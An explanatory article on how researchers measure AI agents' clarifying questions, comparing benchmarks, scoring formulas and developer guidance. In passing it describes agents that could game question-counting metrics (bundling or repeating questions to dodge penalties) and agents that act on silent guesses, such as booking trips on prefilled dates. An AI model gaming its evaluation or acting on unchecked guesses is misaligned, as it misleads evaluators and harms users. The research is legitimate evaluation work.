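# Pricing questions and interruptions in evaluations of AI agents

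## What an agent's question costs and why success scores miss it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a code editor, to carry out a task over several steps, and that can message its user while it works. Many of those messages ask for a missing detail or for permission to go ahead. Each request may prevent a mistake, but it also takes the user's time and attention. Researchers who test agents have begun to measure these requests as well as the result of the task. Some count or grade the requests, others cap them, and others subtract a penalty for each one from the agent's score. A single fixed penalty doesn't account for some mistakes being far more harmful than others, so the same question can be a nuisance in one task and prevent serious harm in another.

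In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "Find me milks & creams." in a simulated online shop. The request leaves out the shopper's dietary requirements, desired package size and price limit. The agent can guess and put an ordinary carton of whole milk in the basket. It can look up the price of each carton on its product page, so asking the shopper about that would waste their time. Or it can ask about the shopper's diet, which isn't on any product page.

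A clarifying question, like the one about diet, asks the user for information the agent lacks. A confirmation request asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it ("Shall I order the two-litre carton?"). Either one is an interruption if it reaches the user after they have handed the task over.

The "user" in these tests is usually simulated by a language model that has information the agent lacks. The shopper in the milk example reveals a requirement only when the agent asks about it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted details from well-specified office, programming and tool-use tasks. Their simulated user answers questions about the deleted details and leaves everything else to the agent's judgement. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, used a stricter version for programming and database tasks, in which the agent gets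 back either the missing fact or the fixed phrase "irrelevant question". Questions don't disrupt a language model's work or free time as they might a person's, so these tests don't measure the burden of interrupting someone unless the researchers add it.

### What a completion score leaves out

The task reward is a benchmark's score for the result alone, usually a number between 0 and 1. In the shopping test, it depends on how well the purchase matches the shopper's full list of requirements, not on the conversation that led to the purchase.

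Suppose the milk comes in three package sizes and the agent picks one at random. It has a one-in-three chance of picking correctly, and when it does, it scores the same as an agent that asked. Trinh and colleagues criticize coding benchmarks in general for giving an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same score as one that asked about it. Scoring over repeated attempts makes the problem worse. Both they and Pu and colleagues report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. An agent guessing among three sizes would succeed at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). That is a respectable score for an agent that knows nothing about what the user wants, and a user placing a real order gets only one attempt.

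Success rates count lucky guesses and sound inferences alike, so they make it hard to tell how often agents guess in practice. When Pu and colleagues deleted one detail from tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 60.5% of them without being able to ask anyone, down from 100% with the full instructions. Some of those successes must have been sound inferences from context and others luck. Repeated runs help to separate the two. The researchers call a gap benign if agents always succeed without the missing detail, divergent if they succeed on some runs but not others, and outcome-critical if they never succeed. One would expect to find the lucky guesses among the divergent gaps. Of the 285 altered tasks that the researchers released, 94 are divergent, but they chose the mix, so that share doesn't show how common such gaps are in ordinary work.

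Trinh and colleagues instead designed their test to remove luck. They kept a task only if agents that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time. One of their database tasks, for instance, requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". This filter stops guesses from succeeding, but it also means that guessing is never the right choice for any of the planted gaps. Such a test can catch an agent that should have asked and did not, but it is less useful for evaluating how an agent handles gaps it could safely fill itself, which is a large part of a considerate assistant's work.

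Success scores also fail to penalize unnecessary questions. An agent could ask the shopper ten questions, all answered on the product pages, then buy the right carton and get the same full reward as an agent that bought it without asking anything. Because a simulated user answers without complaint, an extra question will often raise the task reward and rarely lower it, so a developer who trained an agent on task reward alone would have little reason to discourage questions. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent asking fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

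### What the user pays

Pu and colleagues divide the downsides of a question into interruption, delay and lost trust. Splitting interruption further helps because its parts respond to different remedies.

- The user has to notice the message, drop what they were doing, and later find their place again. This cost depends on the moment and hardly at all on how good the question is.
- They have to read the message. A short question about one thing goes quickly, and a paragraph that bundles several requests in technical language does not.
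- They have to work out an answer. A shopper knows at once whether they avoid lactose. They may have to walk to the fridge to say how much milk is left.
- The task may stand still until the reply comes. If the user is asleep, a question that takes five seconds to answer can cost eight hours.
- Too many questions make users doubt the agent. This loss falls on later tasks, when the user checks more of the work or stops delegating, so no score for a single task can contain it.

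The delay a question causes and the effort it takes to answer do not rise and fall together. A yes-or-no confirmation sent at midnight is easy to read but can cause a long delay, while a complicated question during a live conversation causes little delay but takes effort to answer. Any single penalty per question has to average over such cases.

The cost of a question also depends on the kind of work. Pu and colleagues note that clarification takes little effort in a chat, and that people expect it, because the user is already there and typing. They focus on what they call long-horizon workflows, in which an agent takes dozens to hundreds of actions in sequence with little supervision. Users delegate such work so that they can stop attending to it, and each question takes away part of that benefit. Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent would ask when the expected value of the information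 exceeds these costs. In their experiments, though, they studied the value of the answers and the cost of the questions separately, and left combining them to future work.

### Exchanges that do not count

Zhang and colleagues charge only for discretionary requests, which they define as those the agent chooses to make for clarification, confirmation or a response to a suggestion. They do not charge for exchanges that the test environment's rules require. The main examples come from customer service, where an agent may have to authenticate the customer before opening an account, or get explicit approval before certain actions.

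These messages are exempt because the agent has to send them, and charging for them would reward it for breaking the rules. But the line between required and optional requests is fuzzy. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to sort the requests. It agreed with human labels 91.0% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other only 90.0% of the time. An agent could also try to avoid the charge by adding an optional question to a required one, so Zhang and colleagues charge for any message that adds an optional request.

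Compulsory messages also burden the customer. If a company requires confirmation at every step, its agent can have no interruptions counted against it and still be exhausting to deal with. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate check that counted the compulsory exchanges as well, which is a sensible way to measure the total burden and not only the part the agent controls.

Companies tend to require confirmation for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payments and cancellations. An evaluation that exempts those confirmations therefore leaves out some of the moments when asking is most clearly worthwhile. The questions it still counts are the ones the rule-writers did not think important enough to require. Such a test may be a good measure of whether an agent pesters people over small things, but a poor measure of whether it stops before a serious error that the rule-writers did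 not foresee.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Weighing the benefit of engaging users against the disruption to them goes back at least to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, built LookOut, a program that worked inside the Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then chose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment without asking.

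The choice rests on expected utility, the average value of an option when one weights each outcome by its probability. Write g for the probability that the user wants the service. Then

expected utility of acting = g × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − g) × (value of acting when the user does not).

The expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest expected utility. Horvitz put values on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

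| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when g is below about 22%, acting is best above about 89%, and asking is best in between. If the user is busy, so that both values for asking fall by 0.2, asking is best only between 44% and 67%. If they fall by 0.3, the program should never ask. Horvitz's general result also has two threshold probabilities, one between inaction and dialogue and one between dialogue and action, and both depend on the circumstances. He stressed that the user's attention is one of those circumstances, since an unwanted intrusion does more damage when someone is deep in other work.

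LookOut could do this because its problem was small. It offered one service, and a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages supplied the probability. It also came with default values that users could change, and users who preferred not to work with utilities could set the two thresholds directly. If nobody answered its question, the program waited, displayed an apology and disappeared. A present-day agent faces many possible gaps in one task, and usually nobody has told it how likely its guess is to be right or how much the user could lose.

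The same reasoning applies here, except that an agent that has accepted a task can seldom do nothing. Once it has looked up what it can, it must mostly choose between asking and acting on its best guess. Which is better depends on the chance that the guess is wrong and on the stakes, meaning the loss to the user if the agent acts on a wrong guess. An agent shows calibrated deference if it asks when the expected loss from acting is greater than the cost of asking, and otherwise acts. Timid over-asking means asking when the expected loss is smaller than that cost, and under-asking means acting on a guess when the expected loss is greater.

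None of these terms refers to how many questions an agent asks. In the milk example, a wrong guess about package size leaves the shopper with too much milk, while a wrong guess about diet could make someone with an allergy ill. An agent that asks about size and guesses about diet has both over-asked and under-asked in a single order, even though one question seems like a moderate number. The outcome doesn't determine whether the agent should have asked, either. Asking about diet is still right if the shopper turns out to have no allergy and the answer doesn't change what the agent buys.

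### What developers tell their agents

Companies that build agents now give them written guidance on this trade-off, but the guidance contains no numbers. OpenAI publishes its guidance in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for agents in September 2025, including that an agent should act within an agreed scope of autonomy and control its side effects.

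In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that the agent and the user should instead share an understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI told models to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person and to avoid trivial clarifying questions. When the user's goals are unclear and the agent can act in the world, models were to err on the side of caution and minimise "expected irreversible costs", which is close to a prose version of Horvitz's calculation. OpenAI also gave a reason other than wasted time to keep confirmations rare: users who must approve trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything.

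In one worked example, a user asks an agent to book flights, a hotel and transport for a business trip to London through a saved account. The agent's approved response is to send one message before it starts, listing its assumptions (non-stop flights if possible, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total of $4,000) and asking whether they are right. This replaces perhaps half a dozen interruptions with one, which comes while the user is still paying attention.

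OpenAI has since revised the document. The latest revision, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that control of side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. In the 2025 edition it was a root-level principle, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, whereas users and developers could explicitly override user-level defaults. If those levels still work the same way, users now have more room to ask for fewer checks. Infobae also describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible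 and lets the person correct it. This is a useful compromise between guessing silently and stopping to ask, though it suits a comparison of job offers better than a payment, which may go through before the user can correct the assumption.

OpenAI still expects its agents to do a good deal of guessing. Its *our approach to the model spec* says that in agentic work, the model should fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions that Anthropic likewise guides its Claude models with a written "constitution" of principles.

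Written guidance of this kind leaves the hard judgements to the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A phrase like "trivial clarifying questions" gives an agent little help in deciding whether to interrupt when the likely loss is close to the cost of the question, which is what makes a case difficult. According to CNA, OpenAI cautions that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated document.

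## Counting questions and separating needed from unneeded ones

Written guidance leaves open how many questions are too many. Evaluators who want a figure usually start by counting questions, which requires a rule for what one question is. Suppose the shopping agent sends one message: "What size carton do you want, do you avoid lactose, and is there a price limit?" This message interrupts the shopper once but contains three requests.

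Pu and colleagues would count this message once, because they count calls to the tool that sends the agent's messages to the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate apps on a simulated iPhone, would count three requests, because it uses a language model to split each message into separate requests. It also counts a request again each time the agent repeats it. Trinh and colleagues would count the message once, but their simulated user fills at most one gap per question, so the agent would have to write again to learn the rest.

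The number of messages measures how often the shopper has to stop what they are doing, and the number of requests measures how many answers they have to give. An agent scored only on messages can improve its score by packing ten requests into one long paragraph, while an agent scored only on requests gains nothing by grouping related questions, which many users would prefer. Ning and colleagues publish the number of messages alongside their request-based scores, which seems the better practice. Setting a hard limit on questions also requires choosing which of the two to count. Neither count measures how much effort an answer takes.

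A third option is to count turns, where a turn is one message from the agent and the user's reply. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made 750 programming problems vague in three different ways, which gave 2,250 test tasks, and wrote a fixed script for the user's answers. For each missing requirement that the agent managed to clear up, they noted the turn in which it did so, and then took the average:

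average turns to clarify = sum of the turn numbers ÷ number of requirements cleared up

An agent that clears up three requirements in its first message scores 1, while one that asks about them one at a time scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2. GPT5-Coder averaged 1.49 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.40. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to planning. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about a data type, wait for the reply, and only later identify that it also needed a sort order.

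Requirements that the agent never asks about don't enter this average, so an agent isn't penalized for giving up early. Aider-GPT5 averaged 1.58 turns, close to the best score, but cleared up only 40% of the missing requirements, against 95% for GPT5-Coder. Li and colleagues therefore add a second score in which a requirement earns 1 point if the agent clears it up in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and nothing if it never does. They divide the total by the number of missing requirements, which gives GPT5-Coder about 0.72 and Aider-GPT5 about 0.29. But useless questions still don't lower the score unless they delay a useful one, so an agent that asks thirty questions in its first turn could get full marks.

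### How LHAW removes information from a task

To tell needed questions from unneeded ones, a tester has to know what information the agent was missing. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI deleted the details themselves, from tasks in three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software projects). The procedure has three steps.

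1. A language model breaks the instructions into pieces of information and labels each as a goal, a constraint, an input or background context. It rates how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily the agent could work the value out (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority of a piece is criticality × (1 − guessability). An attendance file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, while an output filename known only to the user gets 1.
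2. The model rewrites the instructions without one or two of these pieces. From a payroll task, for example, it cut the words asking the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings. The agent still had the attendance data, the salary rates and an order to create a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, which is a fair hint.
3. Agents attempt the rewritten task several times, normally three, and the researchers record which checkpoints each attempt passed and failed.

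The researchers use these end states to sort the gaps into the three classes introduced earlier. A gap is outcome-critical if no attempt succeeds, divergent if results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds. They discard a rewritten task if every attempt ends in the same "failure" and a language model judges that the agents followed the new wording. For example, cutting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for all users.

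With only three attempts, a gap can be classed as outcome-critical by chance. The agent guessing among three carton sizes would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. The class also depends on which model attempts the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. A question that GPT-5.2 needed to ask could therefore have wasted the user's time if Sonnet 4.5 had asked it.

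The released tasks simply delete details, which may make the gaps easier to notice. In a separate trial on 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, deleting details produced 146 outcome-critical gaps, and replacing the same details with vague phrases such as "the file" produced 173. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, whereas a missing detail may prompt them to ask a question.

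### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues ran each altered task with and without a way to ask the user. In the runs with the asking tool, they also told the agent that the task might be missing critical information and that it should ask for missing details, so these figures describe agents with a push towards asking. Their measure of efficiency is

gain per question = (score with asking − score without asking) ÷ number of questions

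On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points from about 287 questions spread over 300 runs, which gives 0.08. Because the bottom of the fraction is the total for the whole experiment, a benchmark with twice as many tasks would halve the result for the same behaviour. The ratio is therefore useful only for comparing models on the same set of tasks. These are the results on MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Runs with a question | Pass@3 without asking | Points gained by asking | Gain per question |
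|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 32 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 26 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 31 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 21 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 32 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. The SWE-Bench Pro results are stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 over-asks. Without asking, it solved every benign and divergent variant at least once in three attempts, so its whole gain came from the 31 outcome-critical variants out of 100. It asked something in 81% of its runs, so even if it asked in every run of those 31 variants, it also asked in more than 70% of its runs on the other 69, which it had solved without asking.

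The Gemini models, by contrast, asked few questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash asked none, and Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs there, though it had less need to ask.

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the agents' questioning. It found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and under-asking in 21% and 31%, respectively. The judge examined only runs that contained a question, so it missed those in which the agent should have asked but never did. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one, and the judge found some problem with the wording of questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs.

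Gain per question is a flawed target for agents because it can favor asking too few questions. Suppose a first question adds 20 points to the score and a second adds 10. Gain per question falls from 20 to 15, so the agent that stops after one question looks better. But if each interruption is as bad for the user as losing 3 points, the agent that asks both questions ends with 30 − 6 = 24 points, and the agent that asks one ends with 17. Any new question that adds less than the average so far lowers the ratio, even when it adds more than the interruption takes away and so leaves the user better off.

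The same thing happened in one of Pu and colleagues' own experiments, which varied how the user was described to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it 300 times on MCP-Atlas under each description. When the user was described as a busy executive who should be disturbed only if the agent would otherwise make a factual error, the model asked 124 questions and its average checkpoint score (credit for partial progress) rose by 16.7 points. When the user was described as a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The published gain per question fell from 0.13 to 0.09.

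The extra 142 questions come to just under half a question per run and added 8.9 points per run, or roughly 19 points for each extra question. With 3 points deducted for each question, the supervisor's agent did much better despite its worse ratio. Asking the executive fewer questions was right only if that person's attention was worth more than about 19 points a question, which the ratio doesn't measure.

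Gain per question can also flatter an agent that hardly asks. The highest value for any model, 0.24, belongs to Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points there and got 0.04. (The ratios for this benchmark don't follow from the published question counts as they do for the other two, so the exact figures are doubtful.)

### Grading questions with Ask-F1

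Trinh and colleagues grade the questions directly. Each of the 300 tasks in their benchmark, HiL-Bench, contains three to five planted gaps, which they call blockers. A blocker can be a missing fact, an ambiguous phrase, or a contradiction, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

The agent discovers most blockers only as it works. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it had its usual database tools, but found only 11% when it had just the task description and the ability to ask. Asking everything at the start therefore doesn't work well here, though it would suit a user who is about to walk away.

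The score combines two fractions:

precision = questions that target a blocker ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent facing five blockers asks 50 questions and resolves four. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 44%.

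As written, the definition of precision counts a question as relevant if it targets a blocker, even one the agent has already resolved. If the agent in the example had spent its 46 wasted questions repeating its four good ones, its precision would be 100% and its Ask-F1 89%, but the user would be just as annoyed. Ning and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the number of distinct needed details by the number of requests.

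These are combined results for some of the models on the database and software tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved (pass@3) | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |

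Most of these tasks were within the models' abilities. Given all the missing facts at the start, the four models that Trinh and colleagues studied in detail solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. When the models had to ask for those facts, they went wrong in different ways. The database tasks had about four missing facts each. GPT-5.4 asked an average of 1.7 questions per database task and failed to ask about most of the missing facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6, but only 36% of its questions addressed a missing fact.

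A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean more solved tasks. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 had an Ask-F1 of 36% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 30%, yet GPT-5.4 solved 1.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 9.4%. With full information, they solved about the same share, 67% and 69%. Only about a quarter of Opus 4.6's questions addressed a blocker, compared with half of GPT-5.4's, but Opus 4.6 asked more than twice as many questions and resolved more blockers. In this benchmark, an agent produces a working result only if it resolves every blocker in the task.

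### The price inside Ask-F1

Ask-F1 has no explicit price per interruption, but one can work out what it charges. Take a task with k blockers and an agent that resolves each with one question, then asks w more questions to no purpose. Recall is 1 and precision is k ÷ (k + w), which gives

Ask-F1 = 2k ÷ (2k + w)

The score is 1 when the agent wastes no questions. In a task with k blockers, the first wasted question lowers it to 2k ÷ (2k + 1), a drop of 1 ÷ (2k + 1). The drop is 0.33 with one blocker, 0.14 with three and 0.09 with five. The same needless question therefore lowers the score almost four times as much in a one-blocker task as in a five-blocker task, although the user loses the same few seconds. Each further wasted question lowers the score by less. For example, with one blocker, the second lowers it by 0.17, half as much as the first.

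Ask-F1 penalizes a missed blocker only slightly more than a wasted question. An agent that asks good questions about four of five blockers and overlooks the fifth scores 0.89, a loss of 0.11, while one wasted question lowers the score by 0.09. But an agent that overlooks a blocker almost certainly fails the task, while one that wastes a question can still complete it.

If an agent has asked n questions and resolved h of k blockers, each with a separate question, its Ask-F1 is 2h ÷ (n + k). To maximize its expected Ask-F1, it should ask another question only if the chance of resolving a new blocker is above h ÷ (n + k), which is half its current score. An agent that has resolved four of five blockers with four questions would need a chance above 44% of resolving the last one. If completing the task were worth 100 points to the user and each question subtracted 3, a 3% chance would be enough.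 The agent that asked 50 questions needs only a 7% chance to justify another. The threshold depends on how well the agent's earlier questions went, not on how much the user could lose.

Trinh and colleagues add up questions and blockers across a whole domain before computing the published scores. This evens out the differences between tasks with few and many blockers but doesn't change how the bar works.

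Ask-F1 is undefined for a single task without blockers, because recall becomes 0 ÷ 0, as does precision if the agent rightly asks nothing. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers. This avoids the problem, but it also means the benchmark never tests whether an agent can follow clear instructions without asking questions. A developer could add tasks without blockers and pool the counts across all tasks, so that every question asked on the added tasks would lower precision.

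Pooling wouldn't help with blockers of unequal importance. In the milk order, one agent might ask only about package size and another only about allergies. Both would have perfect precision and 50% recall, giving them the same Ask-F1 of 0.67. Trinh and colleagues reduce this problem by admitting only blockers that would spoil the result if left unresolved. Each blocker then has the same effect on the pass mark, though a wrong deprecation warning and a wrong medical query may still do very different amounts of harm.

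Trinh and colleagues also used these ideas to train a model. Because Ask-F1 gives an agent little feedback during a task, they replaced it with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a new blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus equal to the share of blockers found. With four blockers, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new one.

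After training on 120 tasks in one domain, Qwen3 32B had better precision and recall on 30 unseen tasks and solved more of them, even though training did not reward solving tasks. Some of the improvement transferred between database and software tasks, in both directions. Thirty tasks is a small test. All the training tasks were also missing information, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have started asking unnecessary questions when users had already told it everything.

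### When some tasks need no question

Ning and colleagues built their benchmark with that possibility in mind. The agent can read a record of the simulated user's 3,051 past activities, such as restaurant bookings and payments. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some details, and the researchers label each missing detail as either inferable from the record or ask-only. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past bookings but has to ask about the time and the size of the party. In 41.5% of the tasks, no missing detail is ask-only, so any clarifying question counts against the agent's precision.

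By default, the seven models tested asked too few of the necessary questions. Recall ranged from 10.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 44.2% for Claude Opus 5. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so many of the questions they did ask were repeated or unnecessary. In failed runs, the researchers found that some agents noticed a gap but guessed anyway, while others never noticed there was a choice to make. Giving agents more of the user's history reduced unnecessary questions but didn't help them recognise the necessary ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as the history grew.

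The researchers then told two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting the task.

| Model and instructions | Tasks solved | Recall | Precision | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, standard | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, standard | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to clarify first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

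With prompting, recall rose steeply and precision fell. For every 100 ask-only details in the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 43 requests to 200. The extra 157 requests obtained 59 more details, so fewer than four in ten of them were useful. Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting fixes under-asking but causes over-asking, which fits these counts.

Whether the new instructions are better depends on how much the user minds each message. Claude Sonnet 5 sent 1.13 more messages per task and solved 14.6 percentage points more of the tasks, so the new instructions are better if the user would give up less than about 13 points to avoid one message per task. For Qwen3.8-27B the threshold is about 15 points. An F1 score computed from the same figures also favours the new instructions, rising from 36% to 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 33% to 65% for Qwen3.8-27B, but it would favour them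 even for a user who would give up 20 points to avoid a message and would therefore be worse off with them.

The break-even prices are averages over tasks with very different consequences. In one failed run, an agent booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in. That failure lowers the success rate by the same amount as booking a restaurant table for the wrong number of people.

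## Grading the effort that a question demands

Two questions can both be necessary but take the user very different amounts of work to answer. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and writes only that removing a column from a table gives a confusing error. The agent could ask which steps led to the error. The programmer has just seen it happen and can answer in a sentence. The agent could also ask which function checks the columns. To answer that, the programmer may have to search the code, which is part of the job they were trying to hand over.

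*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that met this bug, failed to reproduce the error, asked for the steps and fixed it. The paper introduces UserVille, a test environment in which a simulated user grades the effort that each question demands. It also introduces PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), a training method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward.

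### Three classes of effort

UserVille starts with precise task descriptions, which a language model rewrites as vague ones. Bug reports shrink from an average of 194 words to 11, and research questions from 97 to 18. The simulated user keeps the precise version, answers the agent's questions from it, and puts each question into one of three classes:

- **Low effort:** the precise description contains the answer, so the user already knows it.
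- **Medium effort:** the description doesn't contain the answer. The user thinks about the question and then replies with something like "I don't know".
- **High effort:** the user would have to do extra work to answer, such as reading documentation or searching the code.

The grader also has criteria for each kind of task. In software work, it distinguishes between questions that can be answered from the bug report and those that require inspecting or debugging code. In research tasks, questions about the user's preferences or the scope of the request are low effort, and the agent should look up facts itself. A question's class depends on where its answer is, so a long, badly worded question can still be low effort.

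A session gets the grade of its highest-effort question, so a session with ten low-effort questions and one high-effort question is high effort. Sun and colleagues compute a proactivity score as the share of sessions that are low effort, so an agent that asks one low-effort question per session gets the same score as an agent that asks twenty.

A session also counts as high effort if the agent receives a vague request, asks nothing and returns a wrong result, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. Without this rule, an agent could get a perfect effort score by never asking anything. However, an agent that asks one easy question and then fails still gets a low-effort grade, even though the user has just as much to repair. The rule also treats a repair that takes a minute the same as one that takes a week.

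### What a high-effort question costs in training

In training, the reward for a session is the task reward plus an effort reward and a preference reward. The effort reward is +0.05 if all the questions are low effort, −0.1 for each medium-effort question, and −0.5 for each high-effort question. Take two sessions that both end in a perfect result, and leave the preference reward aside:

- The agent asks three low-effort questions: 1 + 0.05 = 1.05.
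- The agent asks one question of each class: 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.40.

The training algorithm clips each total to the range from 0 to 1, so 1.05 becomes 1 and 0.40 stays the same. A failed session can't score below 0, however many high-effort questions it contains. A successful session with two high-effort questions scores 0, the same as a failed one.

Asking one high-effort question reduces the score for a full success from 1 to 0.5, while a failure still earns 0. Suppose a task is scored as pass or fail, and the agent would pass 40% of the time by guessing. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer raises the pass rate above 80%. If guessing works 60% of the time, asking is never worthwhile, because even a certain pass would earn only 0.5.

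These thresholds are the same for a bug that misplaces a chart label and one that deletes customer records. Because a success always earns 1, the penalty equals half of what the task is worth to the user. If fixing the label is worth $20, asking the user to search the code for ten minutes is penalized as if it cost $10. If saving the records is worth $20,000, the same request is penalized as if it cost $10,000. A sensible user would gladly spend ten minutes to protect the records, but the reward discourages the agent from asking in both cases.

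Sun and colleagues chose the penalties by experiment rather than deriving them from people's time. They wanted to keep the agent from asking too much or exploiting the reward. In a preliminary trial without bonus or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions, of which 2.39 were good. With penalties alone it asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good, and adding the bonus raised these figures to 1.10 and 1.02. The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also more than half of the good ones.

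The preference reward makes the penalty depend on the user as well. UserVille has 20 kinds of user, including one who dislikes all questions and one who wants at least three. With the user who dislikes questions, the agent loses a full point if it asks anything, even an easy question. This penalty can reflect how much a person minds being interrupted, but it still doesn't account for how much they could lose in the task.

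### Results with and without the effort reward

Sun and colleagues trained the openly available model Seed-OSS-36B on two kinds of task. In function localization, the agent reads a bug report from SWE-Bench Verified and names the functions that need changing. Its task score is the F1 between its list and the correct one. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent searches for answers to difficult research questions, and its task score is the share it answers correctly. All the requests behind these results were vague.

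| Model | Localization: task score | Localization: low-effort sessions | Research: task score | Research: low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2 | 37.6% |
| Full PPP | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6 | 47.7% |
| PPP without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0 | 44.8% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5 | 39.6% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6% | 22.5 | 43.2% |

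With the effort reward, the share of low-effort sessions on function localization doubled and the task score was about 3 points higher. Sun and colleagues explain that agents without this reward tend to send many poor questions instead of asking about what is blocking them. On the research tasks, the reward added only 3 points to the share of low-effort sessions, so the evidence that it reduces burden comes mostly from the software work.

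The proactivity score also combines two faults, failing without asking anything and pestering the user with hard questions. Before training, the model asked nothing in about half of its sessions with vague requests, and it got most of the research questions wrong, so failing without asking probably accounts for a large part of its poor score. An agent that pestered the user with hard questions could get the same score.

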